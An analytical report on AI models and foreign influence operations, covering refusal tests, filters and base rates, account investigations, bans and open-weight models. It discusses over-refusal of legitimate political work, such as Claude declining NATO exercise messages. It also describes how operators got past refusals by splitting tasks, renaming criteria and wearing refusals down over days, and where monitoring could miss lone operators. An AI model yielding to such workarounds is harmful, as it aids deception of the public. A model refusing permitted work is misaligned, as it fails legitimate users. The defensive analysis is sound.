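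| Test | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 600 single requests | 99.8% appropriate | 100% appropriate |
| Longer conversations that imitate an influence operation | 90% appropriate | 94% appropriate |

The perfect score doesn't show that the model never wrongly answers harmful requests. A model that wrongly answered 1% of them would still have about a one in twenty chance of getting through 300 without a mistake (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So the test rules out failure rates well above 1%, but not a rate of, say, 0.5%. Anthropic also wrote the requests and decided which answers were appropriate.

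The lower scores in longer conversations matter more, since real operators keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would succeed at least once about 46% of the time (1 − 0.94¹⁰). With a 10% chance, the figure would be 65%. Real attempts aren't independent, however, and each one gives the developer another opportunity to notice. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra monitoring and standing instructions that the models have in normal use, so the public versions may do better.

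An outside test points to the same weakness. *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how testers wore down the refusals of an older Claude model, which paying users could still choose, in a conversation spread over several days. This was a demonstration by determined testers, so it doesn't show how often such attempts succeed.

In its third test, Anthropic measured whether models could plan and run an influence campaign by themselves. With safeguards in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. With the safeguards removed, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks, and Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction. The difference between the two results measures what refusal adds. The results without safeguards also give a rough idea of what an equally capable open-weight model could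 do with its safeguards removed.

None of these tests separately measures how models respond to requests to find or rank a society's divisions. DisElect covers requests for content. Anthropic describes its conversation test in terms of fake personas, fabricated content and deceptive amplification. Its tests of autonomous campaigns may have included choosing an audience, but Anthropic published no separate result for that step. A high score therefore shows that a model tends to refuse to write propaganda, but it is little evidence of how the model would respond to the third request in the table above.

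Testing how models handle a request for a list of grievances would be difficult, because the wording may be the same whoever asks. If a test contained 100 identically worded requests, 50 from mediators and 50 from operators, a model that answered them all would be right half the time, and so would a model that refused them all. Training could not improve on this unless the test also gave the model some context, such as the user's earlier requests. A good test would vary that context and check whether the model's answers changed with it.

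### Legitimate work that models turn away

Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal. Researchers have to measure it as well as refusal of harmful requests, because a model that declined every question about elections would get a perfect score on DisElect's 2,200 malicious requests.

Refusals have also affected research. Claude declined to write either conciliatory or confrontational messages for the NATO centre's exercise on the farmers' protests. This was consistent with Anthropic's 2024 rules, which banned advocacy for any position, however honest.

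Anthropic's test from April suggests that this problem has shrunk. Sonnet 4.6 made about one mistake in 600 requests and Opus 4.7 made none, so both helped with essentially all of the 300 legitimate requests, including the campaign material that Anthropic's 2024 policy would have banned. The test probably contained few borderline requests, though, such as a scholar asking for examples of sectarian propaganda from both sides of a civil war, which is harder to approve than a request for help with a leaflet.

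OpenAI's rules prohibit some legitimate political work. A candidate for a town council who wants separate emails for tenants and homeowners can't use ChatGPT to write them, even though she would sign both. OpenAI's stated reason is that the public, civil society and governments need more time to adapt to AI. The restriction probably hurts small campaigns that can't afford a copywriter the most.

Uneven refusal can do political damage even when it is rare. If a model declines to write for one party more often than for another, as the few cautious models in the DisElect study tended to, the party's supporters have a fair complaint that a foreign operator can exploit. Before each launch, Anthropic scores how evenly its models engage with views across the political spectrum. Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 96%. These scores cover the balance of answers generally, which isn't quite the same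 as the balance of refusals.

### One operator among thousands of analysts

Developers also use automated filters, which flag suspicious requests for the company to block or review. Because almost all users are innocent, even an accurate filter flags many innocent users for each operator it catches. The software in the earlier example, which searched for members of a religious minority, had the same problem, but it is worse here because operators are far rarer than members of that minority.

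Suppose that users make 1,000,000 requests for political analysis and that 50 of them come from operators. A filter catches 90% of the operators' requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 45 requests from operators and about 10,000 from other users, so about one in 223 flagged requests comes from an operator.

If the developer blocked all of these requests, it would turn away more than 200 honest ones for each operator's request it stopped. Having staff review them at five minutes each would take about 840 hours, or five months of full-time work for one person. Many reviews would also be inconclusive, because human reviewers can't tell someone's purpose from a request for a list of grievances either.

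The main way to improve the filter is to reduce its false alarms, because catching 100% of operators instead of 90% would add only five real cases.

| Honest requests wrongly flagged | Operators' requests flagged | Honest requests flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45 | 10,000 | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 45 | 1,000 | 4% |
| 0.01% | 45 | 100 | 31% |

To be reasonably sure that a filter has reached the last row, wrongly flagging no more than 0.01% of legitimate requests, a developer would have to run it on about 30,000 of them without a mistake. Anthropic's 300 legitimate requests are too few to distinguish such a filter from one that wrongly flags 0.5%.

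The 50 operators are an assumption, but Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives real figures from an analysis of 250,000 conversations in a single week. About 5.75% of American conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and about 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. Requests that broke the company's election rules appeared in about 0.002%, or about five in every 250,000 conversations.

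A rate of 0.002% of all conversations equals about 350 in every million political conversations, seven times the 50 in the example. At that rate, the filter would flag about 10,300 conversations, of which about 315, or one in 33, would be real cases. Most of these rule-breakers are probably not working for a foreign state, and the count would miss operators who disguised their purpose well, because Anthropic could count only the requests it recognised as violations.

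On Election Day, more than 5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, about ten times the share in October, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Anthropic also reported that misuse remained rare. A filter that looked only at election conversations would have raised roughly ten times as many false alarms, on the day when wrongly blocking an answer about a polling place does the most harm.

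A second filter can remove many of the false alarms, but the two tend to make the same mistakes. For example, both will flag a mediator's question about which insult could start a riot.

### Why splitting a task weakens refusal

A model judges a request by its contents, but the harm in an influence operation often comes from how the tasks are combined. Most of these tasks are ordinary office work. The Chinese team that campaigned against data centres had ChatGPT extract usernames from text, strip out hyperlinks and format data for worksheets. Any marketing department does the same, and a model that refused such requests would be useless to millions of people. Only a few steps, such as inventing a persona, show signs of deception, and an operator can do those by hand.

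Operators can also get around refusals that depend on wording. The operator in the Central African Republic got past Claude's objection to scoring staff articles just by renaming the criteria. Such refusals work best against people who describe honestly what they are doing, as operators sometimes do because they are careless or expect no objection.

A model with access to a whole conversation has a better chance of recognising the plan, but Anthropic's scores suggest that longer conversations also give the user more opportunities to wear down its refusals. If the user spreads the parts over several conversations, accounts or companies' models, no single model has enough information to judge. Developers can partly make up for this by having investigators review an account's activity over weeks and ban it if necessary.

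A model can refuse one request and still give the same user a lot of help. The headline of Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) refers to ChatGPT's refusal to plan the campaign against Takaichi, but ChatGPT also carried out the same user's routine requests to edit status reports.

### Refusing more or refusing less

The case for refusing more requests is strongest for writing, the use of AI that developers report most often. Refusing requests for fake identities also does the least harm to honest users. Even imperfect refusal is useful because it slows down careless or poorly funded operators.

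Some refusals protect particular people. When the operator in the Central African Republic wanted real people named as militants, Claude refused. The propaganda continued, but Claude didn't supply those names, which may have made a serious difference to those people. Refusing to write a complaint about tariffs doesn't offer this kind of protection, because the operator can easily find another way to make the complaint.

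Developers can also argue for caution while they learn. OpenAI's 2021 policy didn't permit tools that generated tweets. Such a ban would be absurd now, but few people used language models then, so it did little harm and left time to see what operators would do. A similar argument might apply to new abilities, such as running a campaign without human help.

One argument for refusing less is that the known operators rarely used a language model to find social divisions, so strict rules on political analysis would prevent little and would burden scholars and mediators every day. Another is that such rules would let a private company decide which political questions people may ask.

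Another objection is that refusal can keep the developer from seeing what an operator is doing. An operator who gets only refusals may switch to an open-weight model that nobody monitors. If the user who planned the campaign against Takaichi had done so, OpenAI would have learned much less about it. This may justify briefly answering harmless requests from a suspicious account while investigators look into it, but not writing an operator's propaganda in order to watch him.

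The evidence suggests that models should by default refuse to impersonate locals or inflame one group against another, but should answer questions about a country's divisions unless the user reveals a hostile aim. Some operators would still get good summaries of other countries' quarrels, but this does little harm as long as newspapers are nearly as useful to them.

If a model became much better than a local journalist at predicting which grievance would turn two groups against each other, its ranking of grievances would be worth withholding from most users, and mediators might need some form of verified access. Anthropic already runs verified-access programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. The published tests don't measure this predictive ability, so a developer relying on them could miss the improvement.

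## Banning accounts, sharing intelligence and the limit set by open-weight models

A model can't distinguish a mediator from an influence operator based on one request for a list of grievances. The developer's staff are better placed to do so because they can review everything an account has done.

### What an account shows

Language and working hours often contradict an operator's cover story. In February 2026 OpenAI described accounts that drafted emails offering paid consulting work to American officials. The senders claimed to work for a Hong Kong firm, but they wrote their prompts mostly during mainland Chinese office hours and in the simplified characters used on the mainland. Hong Kong usually uses traditional characters.

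An account's other requests can also suggest a link to a state. The users who requested cartoons about American tariffs asked for risk assessments about protests, petitioners and crowd movements in Shanghai. OpenAI took this as a sign of links to China's public security system, though it couldn't identify the institution.

Repetition helps AI companies connect accounts. A supporter of Bangladesh's Awami League, a party now out of power, ran a program that used 29 accounts to ask Claude repeatedly for the same batch of 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image descriptions. OpenAI also found one account writing for two Iranian operations that researchers had treated as separate.

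Investigators can also compare an account's output with public posts. The French advertising agency's supposedly independent news sites published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, and Anthropic traced their shared hosting to a single operator.

Several weak signs can together be strong evidence. The filter in the earlier example flagged 45 requests from operators and about 10,000 from honest users. Suppose each request comes from a different account, and investigators keep only accounts that work in one country's language and office hours but write posts in the voice of another country's citizens. If 80% of the operators and 1% of the honest users fit that description, 36 operators and about 100 honest users remain. About one in four remaining accounts would belong to an operator, up from one in 223.

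The known cases probably overrepresent careless operators. The Iranian propagandists repeatedly told Claude which institutions they worked for, and their documents carried official footers. An operator who never mentioned an employer would be much harder to identify.

### From filters to investigators

In its 2025 cases, Anthropic used classifiers, which are automated filters, to check prompts and answers for signs of harm. Other software summarised large numbers of conversations so that staff could look for patterns, and human investigators followed up.

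One of the summarising tools is Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe. It works much like the topic modelling that an operator might use to study a foreign public:

1. A language model describes each conversation in a few words, leaving out private details.
2. Software groups the conversations with similar descriptions.
3. A model gives each group a title and a summary.
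4. Software arranges the groups into broader categories that staff can browse.

The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations with known subjects. It put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. Running it on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts producing search engine spam, which staff could have missed by reviewing conversations one at a time.

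The 94% figure measures how well Clio sorts conversations by subject, not how well it finds operators. To protect privacy, Clio also discards any group of conversations that comes from only a few accounts. If applied strictly, that rule would hide a lone operator whose requests resembled nobody else's. Five of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report used a single account.

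Anthropic found seven of the nine cases through its own detection and investigations. The other two began with tips, one from OpenAI and one from the researchers behind All Eyes on Wagner. One of Anthropic's surveillance cases was a clear failure, in which Claude worked for Chinese security officials over many sessions without being stopped.

### What happens after a ban

| Operation | Ban | Aftermath |
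|---|---|---|
| A2Z, which praised Azerbaijan among other subjects | OpenAI, June 2024 | Its social media accounts went quiet, and some resumed in late August |
| Stop News, from Russia | OpenAI, 2024 | Returned by 2025 with fewer images, and used other companies' tools for video |
| Storm-2035, from Iran | OpenAI, August 2024 | Returned by June 2025, posting only on X |
| Kenyan campaign | OpenAI, date not published | The user returned to ChatGPT and also used Claude |
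| Awami League supporter | Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic expects new accounts |

The best evidence that a ban can reduce an operator's capacity comes from OpenAI's *Operation “A2Z”* (2024). The operators had used OpenAI's models to invent personas, analyse other people's posts, and draft and proofread replies. After the ban, the roughly 150 social media accounts OpenAI had identified posted nothing through elections in the European Union, Britain and France. When some resumed posting, a few of their posts seemed to come from another company's AI.

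OpenAI concluded that relying on AI for so many steps had made the operation easier to disrupt. That is plausible, but OpenAI had also shared its findings with other companies, and a paying client may have lost interest. The disruption did very little to protect the public, because the largest following that OpenAI found among the operation's X accounts was 222.

Bans can change how operators work without stopping them. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) cites VIGINUM, which found that Stop News's use of AI images had "fallen drastically" after Meta and OpenAI exposed the operation. The operators turned to videos with an artificial newsreader. One video got 63,300 views and another got 87, while the main X account had 172 followers.

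Storm-2035 seems to have shrunk. OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) found the operation's material on five websites, one Instagram account and more than a dozen X accounts. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) reports that the returning operators posted ChatGPT's comments only on X. But OpenAI thought they were trying harder to keep parts of their work separate, so other parts may have continued without OpenAI seeing them.

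These cases probably understate how often operators switch to another model. A developer can recognise an operator who comes back, but it can't distinguish one who has moved permanently to an open-weight model from one who has given up.

### Sharing findings

The Kenyan campaign is the clearest case of shared intelligence leading to a removal. Anthropic shut it down after a tip from OpenAI. The user had worked with both companies' models, so neither could have seen the whole pattern alone.

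Platforms and AI developers hold different parts of the evidence. After OpenAI shared what it knew about Storm-2035, Meta connected the operation's Instagram account to an Iranian network it had removed in 2022. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2024), in turn, began with technical traces that Meta had published in a quarterly report, which is a practical reason to publish such reports often.

A lead from Meta also started the investigation of "No Bell". OpenAI found a Russian user writing posts for Facebook pages that posed as African news outlets. Meta banned the pages, the largest of which had about 3,000 followers. Since Meta supplied the lead, it might have removed the pages without OpenAI's help.

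Developers say less about what governments do with the findings they receive. Anthropic shares intelligence with authorities "where appropriate" but doesn't report the results. The United States has closed offices that coordinated the government's work on foreign influence. Developers also have to choose carefully which governments to share with, since Anthropic linked one of the operations it stopped to Emirati officials and another to Mali's intelligence service.

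### The privacy objection

A company that looks for influence operations has to examine political conversations, and nearly all of them belong to honest people, some of whom have good reasons to hide. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so Iranian propagandists reached Claude through VPNs, which conceal a user's location. An Iranian dissident would also need a VPN, and would also write about politics in Persian. The account-level signs that help catch operators would therefore flag some of the people most at risk from those operators.

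The developers' main answer is to have software do most of the reading. Clio relies on four safeguards:

- The model leaves private details out of its description of each conversation.
- The system drops groups with too few accounts or conversations.
- The model leaves private details out of the group summaries.
- Another model checks the summaries and removes any group that still contains private information.

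Tamkin and colleagues count information as private if it could identify a person, a small organisation or a village. In a test on 5,000 real conversations, no private information reached the final summaries. However, the test may have produced too few summaries to reveal occasional leaks. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum group size. At that size, 5,000 conversations would make at most 100 groups. If 3% of summaries leaked something, a test of 100 summaries would have about a one in twenty chance of finding no leaks (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't offer a formal guarantee.

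Clio's safeguards also don't protect someone whose account investigators open. Investigators who read all the accounts in the earlier example would see the conversations of about 220 honest users for each operator they found. Checking first for the combination of language, hours and false identities would reduce this to about three. Better detection therefore also protects privacy, although the first check is a kind of monitoring. Threat reports describe the accounts that companies banned, not those that investigators read and cleared, so outsiders can't judge how many honest users have had their conversations read.

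An independent auditor could count the cleared accounts without publishing anyone's conversations. Developers could also delete the material once an investigator had cleared the user. They could require stronger evidence for giving a user's name to a government than for closing an account, because wrongly reporting a dissident could do much more harm than wrongly banning a user.

### What remains after a download

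Filters, account histories and bans work only while the model runs on the developer's computers. A downloaded open-weight model is still trained to refuse some requests, but people can alter its files to remove the refusals, and some publish the altered versions. The licence still applies, though the developer can't see who is breaking it.

The best-documented state-backed user of such a model is CopyCop, the Russian network also known as Storm-1516. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counted about 300 new fake sites in 2025 and concluded that the operators very likely ran altered versions of Meta's Llama 3 on their own servers. The evidence includes computer code visible in a television interview and text that the model left in articles. According to The Washington Post and the US Treasury, the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service,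 helped pay for the servers.

Running its own model had drawbacks. The suspected versions are small, and altering a model can make it worse at following instructions. Several sites published the model's notes on how it had rewritten an article. John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow who very likely runs the sites, complained in January 2025 that there were no very good models for promoting Russian news. He asked the state news agency TASS for articles to train one.

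CopyCop ran a site that posed as a grassroots movement for Alberta's independence and accused Canada's government of stealing the province's wealth. Albertans were already calling for a referendum, so the operators didn't need a model to find this regional division. Chinese police and GoLaxy also reportedly use open-weight models, but nobody has published evidence of how well those models map a foreign society.

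### Would the proposed remedies reach small models?

Before releasing a model, developers could test how easily outsiders can remove its safeguards and what it can do without them. This would be worthwhile for a future model that was unusually good at provoking hatred, because a developer can't recall a released model the way it can close an account. Testing would do nothing about Llama 3, which is already on many people's computers, or about software that sorts posts by stance or groups accounts by their links. Both kinds of software existed before ChatGPT.

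A law that required a government licence to release powerful models would have the same gap. Other countries would also have to adopt it, since DeepSeek and Qwen are Chinese. If the law covered models small enough to sort posts, it would also apply to thousands of harmless research projects.

The best evidence for chip export controls concerns surveillance inside China. Benson and Goldstein studied leaked documents from Geedge Networks, which sells censorship technology and wanted to use language models to predict which citizens might cause trouble. In 2024 its researchers discussed a shortage of advanced chips and then moved towards knowledge graphs, an older method that stores people and their connections in a database. Benson and Goldstein argue that the controls slowed the work and gave other countries more time, but they expect China to find ways around the controls.

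Mapping a dispute requires far less computing than following a whole population. A single machine classifying one post a second would finish the 634,448 items in GoLaxy's weekly report on Taiwan in just over a week. Even the four million posts a day that GoLaxy claimed to collect from X would need only about 47 such machines. Export controls on the most advanced chips can't realistically prevent classification on this scale.

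Limits on bulk data sales would protect individuals more than they would prevent foreign states from mapping social divisions. A US Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 restricts sales of Americans' sensitive data, such as precise locations and health records, to China, Russia, Iran and a few other countries. That makes it harder to build files on named people. But an operator can use public posts, newspapers and published polls to learn what divides Americans, without buying anything from a data broker.

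Platforms may have more influence here because they control access to posts. GoLaxy, for example, collected far less from Facebook than from X. Tighter limits on automated collection would make mapping social divisions slower and less complete. The limits would also hamper research on foreign influence unless platforms gave researchers separate access.

### Models or distribution

The argument for concentrating on distribution is that an audience is harder to replace than a writing tool. Someone who loses ChatGPT can write seven tweets by hand in a few minutes, but rebuilding an X account with 600,000 followers, like the one that carried the most-viewed Rybar tweet, may take years. CopyCop also supports this argument, since it appears to use small, flawed models, yet Recorded Future finds that its stories routinely reach Categories Three and Four of the Breakout Scale, largely because pro-Russian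 influencers share them.

Platforms can't easily remove those influencers, many of whom post under their own names. Public exposure can warn journalists and readers, but operators adapt to it too. Recorded Future (2024) found that CopyCop changed its hosting and left fewer traces of AI use after earlier reports about it. An operator in Storm-2035 asked ChatGPT for an article boasting that Microsoft's exposure of the network proved how effective Iran was.

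AI developers can act against an operation before it publishes anything. Anthropic stopped the Gulf profiling system at the pilot stage, when a social media platform would have had little to find. Developers may also be the only companies able to notice work that needs no public audience, such as the private approaches to Uyghurs in Syria.

Limiting the distribution of public campaigns would probably achieve more than further restricting models, because most AI-written posts already reach few readers. Developers may help most by passing on evidence. In the Burke Institute case, banning the accounts cut off the operators' access to the writing tool, but only the platforms and hosting companies could remove the website and the Telegram channels.
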